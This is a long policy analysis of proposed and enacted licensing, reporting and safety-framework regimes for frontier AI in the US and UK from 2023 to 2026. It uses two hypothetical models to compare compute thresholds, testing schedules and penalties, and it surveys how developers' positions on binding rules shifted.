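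Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It based this figure on the hardware and the length of the training run, and rates its precision as low. Model A has the same amount of training computation.

Model B is hypothetical. It has 1 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate allows six operations for each parameter and each token. Two of these go on making a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four on working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. That gives

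6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

or 5.7 times Model A's total.

### Which model each instrument covers

In this table, "undefined" marks a point that the proposal or policy does not settle.

| Instrument | Model A | Model B | When | Who judges | Can an outsider refuse? | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's agency | Not covered | Probably covered; threshold undefined | Development and release; exact point undefined | The agency, with independent auditors | Yes | Loss of the licence; penalty for never having one undefined |
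| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Covered, since GPT-4 is the example | Almost certainly covered; "sophisticated" undefined | Tests before deployment; moment of licensing undefined | An independent oversight body | Implied by a licence; grounds undefined | Undefined, apart from liability for harm |
| Executive Order 14110 | Not covered | Covered | From the planning stage onwards | Nobody; officials receive the results | No | None in the reporting section; the Defense Production Act has its own |
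| British approach | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | By agreement | The AI Safety Institute tests; the developer decides | No | None |
| Anthropic's version 1.0 | Covered, at ASL-2 | Covered; level depends on tests | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Anthropic | No | None stated |

Altman's agency and the senators' framework were still proposals on 31 December 2023. President Biden had signed his order, but the Commerce Department had until 28 January 2024 to start requiring the reports. Anthropic's policy was in force but applied only to Anthropic, so the last row assumes that Anthropic built both models. Anthropic thought that other companies' leading models probably belonged at ASL-2, like its own Claude 2.

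The three American government proposals disagree about Model A. The senators named GPT-4 as a model whose developer should need a licence. Altman wanted to license only future models, and in June he described these as likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". That description excludes Model A only if somebody has shown that GPT-4 is safe, and Altman did not say whether OpenAI's own tests would count as showing this.

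The order leaves out Model A because it used too little training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is imprecise, but that probably doesn't matter, since it would have to be too low by a factor of almost five for GPT-4 to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was well above any model on the market. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to cross it was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order. The rule still had some use because developers would have had to report larger runs while planning them, but officials learned nothing from it about the models people were using in 2023.

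Model B exceeds the order's threshold by only a fifth, and its developer could avoid the order by using less data. Training the same model on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The order counts all the computing power used, so another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in later stages of training would put the model back at the threshold. The version trained on less data would probably be nearly as capable. A regulator using Altman's preferred capability thresholds, or the senators' word "sophisticated", would have little reason to treat it differently.

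For Model A, the senators' framework also leaves open whether the developer could keep selling GPT-4, which was already on sale, while applying for a licence. The senators expected to fill in such details later. According to Crowell & Moring, Blumenthal told the September hearing that neither he nor Hawley had "pride of ownership" in the text and that they wanted detailed suggestions.

Where penalties exist at all, they are small. The online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) sets the maximum penalty under the Defense Production Act at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. An older edition of the Code applies this to wilful violations of several parts of the Act, including section 705, which covers information gathering. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the computing for Model B would cost about $84 million, or 8,400 times the fine. The prospect of prison would worry an executive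 more. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, but the company would then only have to file the report.

A developer might have fought the order in court instead. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that the Act gave Biden no authority for some of the order's provisions.

### Testing before the 10²⁶ line

Suppose that Anthropic has tested Model A and now starts to train Model B. Its policy requires another test after a fourfold rise in effective compute. If training methods have not improved in the meantime, the test falls at

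4 × 2.1 × 10²⁵ = 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is below the order's threshold and 70% of the way through the run.

A cluster of 53,000 A100 chips performs about 10²⁵ operations a week at full speed. On that cluster, Model B would be due for its test in the ninth week, cross the 10²⁶ threshold at the end of the tenth, and finish after twelve. If Anthropic had meanwhile found methods twice as efficient, the test would be due in the fifth week, after only 4.2 × 10²⁵ actual operations.

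The order would still have applied to Model B first in one respect, because officials would have heard about the run before it started. But they could not have learned from the order's threshold whether the model was dangerous, which Anthropic's test was meant to find out. The test would also have applied to the version of Model B that stopped at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which nobody would have had to report.

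The timing matters because of Anthropic's sixfold buffer between warning and danger. If Model A barely avoids triggering the warning, and the buffer is the right size, the danger begins at just over 6 × 2.1 × 10²⁵ = 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Model B finishes about 5% short of it. Even a small improvement in training methods would use up that margin. Without a test partway through training, Anthropic could have finished a dangerous model before learning that it needed better security.

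### Three changes to the case

Suppose the test at 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP suggests that Model B will soon be able to give serious help with a biological weapon. In one further case, the developer has no scaling policy, and in another, it amends the policy it has.

| Instrument | Model B shows a biological warning sign | The developer has no scaling policy | The developer amends its policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
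| Altman's agency | It can refuse release. Undefined: whether it can stop training midway | The agency's standards apply anyway | The agency's standards stay the same. Undefined: whether it must hear of the change |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Undefined: whether the result must be reported, and whether it justifies refusal | The developer needs risk and testing programmes. Undefined: what they must contain | Undefined: whether a licence holder needs approval |
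| Executive Order 14110 | The developer reports the result and may continue. Undefined: whether this applies before training ends | The developer reports its plans, its security and any tests it has run | No approval needed. Undefined: whether the change itself must be reported |
| British approach | The institute can test if it has access, but cannot stop the model | Ministers can ask for a policy | Ministers cannot block the change |
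| Anthropic's version 1.0 | Training pauses unless ASL-3 containment is ready. Undefined: which result counts as a warning | Does not apply | The board must approve, after consulting the Trust, and the change must be public first |

#### The warning sign

Anthropic's policy has the clearest instructions for the weeks after the warning. If the new tests show that Model A, which is already on sale, has the same ability, Anthropic must stop supplying it to new customers and check whether existing uses are an emergency. Neither Altman's agency nor the order covers Model A.

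Altman's agency might have been stricter than Anthropic about releasing Model B. Senator Ossoff asked Altman whether the law should forbid dangerous abilities or only dangerous acts. Altman said both, according to Hendrix's transcript, and added that there should be limits on what a deployed model is capable of. Anthropic would allow the release of a model with dangerous knowledge if experts could not get past the safeguards to that knowledge. It could also give vetted researchers access to risky biological abilities for work such as cancer research. If Altman meant a model's abilities before safeguards, his agency would have refused a model that Anthropic's policy permitted.

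The order, as published in the Federal Register, calls for red-team results for any "developed" dual-use foundation model. A company could argue that a model still in training is not yet developed, and withhold its results until training ends. It would have a weaker case for withholding details of its security measures, because the order covers those during training.

Once officials had the result, they might not be able to warn the public. Section 705 of the Act requires them to keep information secret if the company asks for confidential treatment, unless the president finds that secrecy is contrary to the national defence. This is sensible for details that would help someone build a weapon, but it also removes much of the pressure that bad publicity might put on the developer.

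Anthropic's policy committed the company, at ASL-3, to set up a process for sharing red-teaming results and information about national security threats with other AI laboratories, within legal and security limits. But it did not require the company to share the same information with a government.

In Britain, the AI Safety Institute planned to test whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The institute might therefore have noticed a danger that Model B's developer had missed. But it would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. The companies agreed at Bletchley Park to let it test models before launch, but this agreement was voluntary. The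 Independent reported that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be needed later.

#### No scaling policy

Anthropic's rules do not apply to a developer without a scaling policy. Under the order, a developer that ran no tests had no test results to report, while a careful developer that found alarming results would have had to send them to officials. The order therefore gave companies a small incentive not to test, although they would have had other reasons to do so, including fear of a disaster.

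The senators' framework deals with this case better. To get a licence, the developer would have to maintain programmes for managing risk and for testing models before deployment. That is roughly half of a scaling policy, but the framework doesn't include a promise to pause. Britain had no comparable power, but its institute intended to study open-source systems too. If the developer published Model B's weights, the institute could test the model without asking permission, but only after the release.

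#### An amended policy

Anthropic's policy sometimes requires an amendment before training can resume after a warning. A company would publish a new version whether it had learned something or lost its resolve.

Outsiders would have trouble telling them apart, because Anthropic publishes amendments in advance but test results only after deployment. They could read a new rule months before seeing the evidence for it, or might never see it.

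Under Altman's proposal, amending its scaling policy would not help a developer that wanted to continue, because the agency would enforce its own standards. The senators' framework makes a licence depend on "maintaining" a risk management programme but does not specify who writes that programme. If the developer's scaling policy counts as the programme, and the developer can change it without approval, then the developer can also change what its licence requires.

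### How the instruments could fill each other's gaps

The order called for test results but did not require tests. A scaling policy provides the tests, a schedule that applies below 10²⁶ FLOP, and a procedure for partly trained models. The senators' proposal lacked grounds for refusal, which they could have taken from Anthropic's policy. For example, a regulator could apply Anthropic's own rule and refuse to let training continue while a model shows a warning sign and the security for the next level is not ready.

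In return, a law could extend the rule to developers that have no policy. A reporting duty that clearly covered models still in training would ensure that officials heard about a warning. In the case of the amended policy, however, under that duty alone, officials would learn that the developer had weakened its rule but could do nothing about it. Somebody outside the company would need the power to reject the amendment or stop the model. Only Altman's agency and the senators' oversight body were meant to have anything like that power.

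The courts could also give a voluntary policy some force. In his June answers, Altman suggested that liability should take account of whether a developer had "developed reasonable safeguards". A judge could compare a company's conduct with its published policy, and the right to sue in the senators' proposal would let victims bring the case. But companies might then write vaguer promises, since specific ones would be easier to use against them. Legal minimum standards would limit how much they could gain by being vague.

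Altman, the senators, the order and Anthropic's policy all left out the number that matters most for Model B, the result on a biological weapons test at which a developer must stop, so combining the instruments would not supply it. Anthropic was working on such a threshold with biosecurity experts, and the British institute had access to knowledge that companies lacked, so they had good reason to work on it together. Until someone set the threshold, a licensing agency would have had to rely on its own judgement about Model B, as the developer would, but without the developer's financial interest in the answer.

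## Licensing and registration in US law after 2023

At the start of 2024, the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier models was the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order, which ended a little over a year later. Three states have since passed their own laws. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models, but it dropped the requirement within weeks. Congress has not passed any bill to license or register frontier models.

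### The end of federal reporting

On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a regulation on 11 September 2024 to make these reports routine. Each quarter, companies would have reported any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months, and any plans to acquire a large computing cluster. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about matters such as security and test results. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

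This would have made a better register than the order alone, because the reports would have covered planned work and been due on fixed dates. A developer that planned Model B's twelve-week run at least three months in advance would have had to report it before it began, though the bureau would still have had no power to refuse it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use it to require the reports again.

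### Two Senate proposals

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that was much narrower than Blumenthal and Hawley's. It dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. It would have covered only models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and were either general-purpose or intended for a sensitive field such as bioengineering.

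The four senators proposed that a developer notify an oversight body before training a covered model and get a licence before releasing it. The licence would depend only on whether the model had sufficient safeguards against those four dangers. Licences could come in tiers, so the developer of a low-risk model might be free to publish its weights, while the developer of a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. The proposal gave the regulator grounds for refusing a licence, which the 2023 framework had lacked. It also gave open-source developers a route to approval, though an agency would still have had to decide which models were safe enough to publish.

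In December 2024, Romney and several colleagues introduced a related bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require any developer whose systems cross a compute threshold to submit its models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

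The bill would require testing, but this is not quite a licence. A developer could not deploy a covered model without taking part, but the model would not have to achieve a set result. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress. A developer that handed over a dangerous model and cooperated fully could argue that it had done everything the law required. The senators had asked for a licensing regime two years earlier. They were now asking for less, but in an actual bill with a numerical threshold. Congress has not passed it. When Steptoe (2026), a law firm, updated its tracker of selected federal AI bills in August 2026, the enacted law it listed was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

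### How the states made safety frameworks binding

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a dramatic change in the political mood after 2023, with the federal government becoming so concerned about overregulation that it opposed state laws on frontier AI. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

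California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. New York and Illinois followed with laws based on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | None | $1 million per violation |
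| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | December 2025 | January 2027 | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Yearly, from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use, how they protect their model weights and how they respond to accidents. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

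In 2023 a company that broke its scaling policy faced no stated penalty. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company for not following its published framework or for making false statements about whether it has. But the company still writes the framework, including the thresholds, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Model B would fall under this law if its developer had enough revenue, while Model A would be below the compute threshold. Suppose Model B showed a warning sign for biological weapons halfway through training. Continuing would be illegal if the developer had promised in its framework to pause, but if it had promised only a review by senior staff, it could hold the review and carry on. California officials could not stop either the training or the release. The law had been in force for nearly eight weeks when Anthropic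 dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, but it did not require companies to make such a pledge.

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This set a legal standard for the model itself but did not require developers to get approval in advance. The governor and legislature later replaced it with something close to California's law. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the legislature had also passed an audit requirement, which negotiators removed after heavy industry involvement. The amended act does include a light form of registration, requiring large developers to file an ownership statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

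Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It was the first of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and the audits begin a year after the rest of it takes effect.

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own standards. The audit should catch a developer that promises monthly tests and runs them once a year, but a developer that promises very little can still pass. A licensing agency would also have to judge the standards themselves.

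The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. How strict they turn out to be will depend partly on officials. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

### The White House order of June 2026

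On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order giving officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. A developer could ask the government whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners got early access.

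The order replaced Biden's compute threshold with a capability threshold. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Because the test is classified, outsiders cannot tell which models are covered or whether the threshold has changed. The test also leaves out biological weapons, which had dominated the debate in 2023.

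Trump's order invited companies to give officials access to their models but did not require them to do anything. It only partly resembles the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, which made companies report but did not give officials access to their models. PPC Land (2026), however, described the two structures as closely matching.

The disclaimer of mandatory licensing in section 3(c) of the order only prevents officials from using that section as their authority to license AI models. It does not otherwise prohibit the government from licensing them, and section 5 preserves whatever powers other laws give to federal departments. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

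### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, or to transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

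Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the restriction essentially forced both models off the market. The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve American customers, but a company that sells access online cannot easily verify every user's nationality.

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is named in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo asking Lutnick about the action. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. The main legal difficulty is that a customer who types a question into a model on Anthropic's computers never receives the model. Export control specialists told Reuters, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, that the regulations do not control such remote access.

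An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers how the department might have avoided the problem. The department might have argued that each answer passes controlled information to a user, but the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled answers. The department might also have put the models on the official list of controlled items. The Biden administration had tried something similar in January 2025, with a rule requiring export licences for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

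More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and he had withdrawn them by mid-July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that his announcement referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong people. An under secretary later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

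For those few weeks an official could refuse permission, so the letter had the central feature of a licence. It still differed greatly from the regimes that Altman and the senators had proposed in 2023, which would have covered every developer above some threshold and told companies about the requirement before they built a model. Lutnick singled out one company after it had put its models into use. Anthropic had no published safety standard to meet, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. The letter was also a poor tool for preventing domestic accidents or attacks by Americans, because export law governs what reaches foreigners.

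### "No such permission is required"

In late June the administration asked OpenAI, without sending it a letter, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source as saying that Lutnick wanted all the relevant parts of the government to have "tested and approved" the model. The source attributed this to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to make the model generally available in the coming weeks, which it did on 9 July.

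A White House official denied that the government had approved the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could legally have ignored the request. But Lutnick had just shown that he could hurt a company's sales, so OpenAI had strong reasons to wait. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models it covered.

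Officials can use informal pressure to respond quickly to a new danger without waiting for Congress. But they can also apply it unequally or drop it without explanation, and a company has no formal refusal to appeal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, did not object to the government having the power to restrict a model temporarily, but wanted Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

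### Licensing the auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were meanwhile working on a federal version of the state laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan had agreed to take part because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, came soon after the June order.

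The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes frameworks and incident reports very similar to California's, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Under the draft, a centre in the Commerce Department would license auditors, called "independent verification organizations", and developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. Unlike the Illinois auditors, these organisations would also judge whether the framework itself was adequate. In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at developing AI models. The draft would not give officials the power to stop a model just because it was dangerous.

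Obernolte introduced a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan's support. It divides developers into tiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
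| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | A binding framework, a yearly compliance audit and an entry in a public register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | A licensed organisation that judges whether the safeguards are adequate |

The safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This resembles the safety case that Gary Marcus asked for in 2023, except that the developer would choose and pay a private organisation to assess it. The bill would let officials raise the compute threshold to exempt models as training runs grew, but not lower it to cover smaller models that better algorithms had made dangerous.

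Registration under the bill would not involve approval, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders. If a verification organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary, who could restrict the model's training, internal use or release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

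The FRONTIER Act would let a model go ahead until an official intervened, whereas a licence would require approval first. This would spare harmless models a delay, but it would depend on someone noticing the danger in time. Defying an emergency order could bring fines of $10 million a day, so nine days of fines would exceed the estimated cost of Model B's computing, roughly $84 million.

According to the summary, federal officials can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That limit looks like a response to the June letter, but it might not have prevented the letter, since Lutnick had referred to diversion risks.

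The original FRONTIER Act would also have overridden the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Its supporters wanted uniform rules across the country, as Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The federal duties would have been stricter than the state ones in several respects, so safety advocates had more to gain from exchanging state rules for federal ones than they had under the earlier draft.

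### The bills and the accord in late 2026

In September, LegiScan (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as awaiting action in committee. House committees had approved 11 other AI measures over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner of Virginia had introduced a bill in July to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Stan reported that the Senate negotiators who wanted a power to block unsafe models were also considering a duty of care for AI companies, and that their draft would have overridden state AI laws.

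Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill of 3 December, would create a full licensing regime, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as in effect formalising what the Trump administration was already doing. They compare it with a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, and with the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would give a regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

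The SAFE AI Act is the only one of these bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capability, an idea that OpenAI's founders had raised as a voluntary agreement in May 2023. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency orders would apply almost immediately.

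The administration still relies on voluntary promises. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

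The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. These promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

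The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

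## Developers' positions on binding rules after 2023

In 2023 AI developers could endorse regulation with little consequence for themselves, because no American legislature was close to passing a law on frontier models. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, and developers had to take a position on specific duties and penalties. Most of the large ones opposed the bill.

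### California's SB 1047

In its final form the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Model A would have been exempt. Model B would have crossed the compute threshold, but its estimated cost of $84 million falls short of the other one. (The bill used average cloud prices, which would probably have made Model B more expensive than that.)

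Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

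The protocol was in effect a compulsory scaling policy. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and released their models without waiting for approval, so the bill did not create a licensing regime. But in the version developers were debating in the summer of 2024, the attorney general could sue a company for large penalties if its protocol fell short of the legal standard, even before any harm had occurred. Developers would have signed certifications under penalty of perjury and submitted them to a new Frontier Model Division, which would also have issued guidance.

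In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Its main objection was to the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices, so officials might punish companies for departing from guesses. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own safety protocols and face liability if a catastrophe followed, and the quality of a company's protocol would count for or against it. Under its proposal, the state could still act before any harm if a company had no protocol or lied about it. Anthropic also wanted to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division from the bill.

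This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's Senate testimony a year earlier, when he said that models should have to pass safety tests before release. Liability after the event is a weak safeguard against a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage. Amodei later defended the company's caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he writes that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 and gives Anthropic's own scaling policy as a warning. He argues that when the list of requirements is fixed, the ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a law than in a company's policy. This is a good argument against detailed standards, but a weaker one against SB 1047, which had each developer write its own protocol and held it to a general standard.

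Legislators accepted much of Anthropic's advice in August. They removed the division and the threat of perjury charges, and softened the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The attorney general could collect penalties only after harm had occurred or when a threat was imminent, but could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, supported the bill.

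OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that Congress should make these rules because they concerned national security, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. The letter did not single out any enforcement power, and Wiener replied that it criticised no provision of his bill. OpenAI's preference for federal law was not new, since it had also addressed its 2023 proposals to Congress. But no licensing bill was moving through Congress in August 2024, and the federal bills OpenAI had endorsed that summer would not have required anyone to test a model. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but was opposing it now that a bill was under consideration.

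Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta argued that it would discourage developers from publishing their models, because they might be liable for what other people did with them.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. Developers had generally asked for high thresholds that would exempt all but the largest models, so Newsom's stated reasons were nearly the opposite of theirs. A year later Newsom signed the milder SB 53, which sets no standard for the model itself.

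### Amodei asks for mandatory testing

A month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic published *The Case for Targeted Regulation*, which urged governments to act within about 18 months. The company wanted a law requiring developers to publish scaling policies, with some way of verifying that they followed them.

Amodei went further at a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, saying that testing had to become mandatory, although governments would need to be careful about how they did it. One of his reasons was that nobody was checking whether companies kept their voluntary promises. Like his Bletchley Park speech, his remarks left open who would judge the results and whether a bad result would stop a release.

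### Altman and Smith return to the Senate

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, opposed European-style rules and asked how harmful a heavy-handed process of prior government approval would be for the United States. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". Asked about the more modest idea of having NIST set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Tech Policy Press, which reported the remark, described a notable shift in posture since 2023.

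There is a strong case that Altman had changed his mind. The agency he proposed in 2023 would have required government approval for both development and release. When he opposed prior approval in 2025, he made no exception for more advanced systems, although they were much closer by then. OpenAI had reported that February that its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Altman had earlier told Senator Ossoff that a licence should cover capabilities such as creating novel biological agents. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and proposed a voluntary partnership with federal testers.

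The other reading is that Altman had always reserved licensing for later systems. He told Senator Hirono in 2023 that he wanted it as systems approached artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI had lobbied in Brussels for light rules on its existing models before he testified. Cruz's question was about heavy-handed regulation on the European model, and a person could think that disastrous and still want licences for a few extremely capable systems. Altman drew a similar line in an October 2026 interview with Politico. According to the summary in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he supported limits and testing requirements at the frontier but opposed licences for models one or two generations behind it.

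The 2025 answer fits either reading, but OpenAI's actions in June 2026 mostly fit the first. By then the company was reporting early signs of AI speeding up its own development, and Altman had told Hirono he was worried about systems of that sort. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he nevertheless urged Congress that month to reject pre-release approvals and to fund testing by the Commerce Department. He did not ask for licences even as the later systems for which he might have been reserving them began to arrive.

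Microsoft's position also shifted. In 2023 it voluntarily committed to supporting licensing. At the 2025 hearing, its president, Brad Smith, joined Altman in urging a hands-off approach, according to Tech Policy Press. Smith said that the race with China would depend on whose technology spread most widely. Arguing against heavy regulation does not formally break Microsoft's commitment, but it does little to fulfil it.

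Meta's position was more consistent. It had never asked for licences, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

### Anthropic rewrites its scaling policy

Anthropic loosened details of its policy several times before it dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026, as the changelog in version 3.1 of the policy shows. In October 2024 it removed the sixfold safety buffer, which it thought the science of testing could not yet support, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent testing had crowded out thorough testing. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each new safety level before training models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first put ASL-3 into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers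 that ASL-3 security had to stop.

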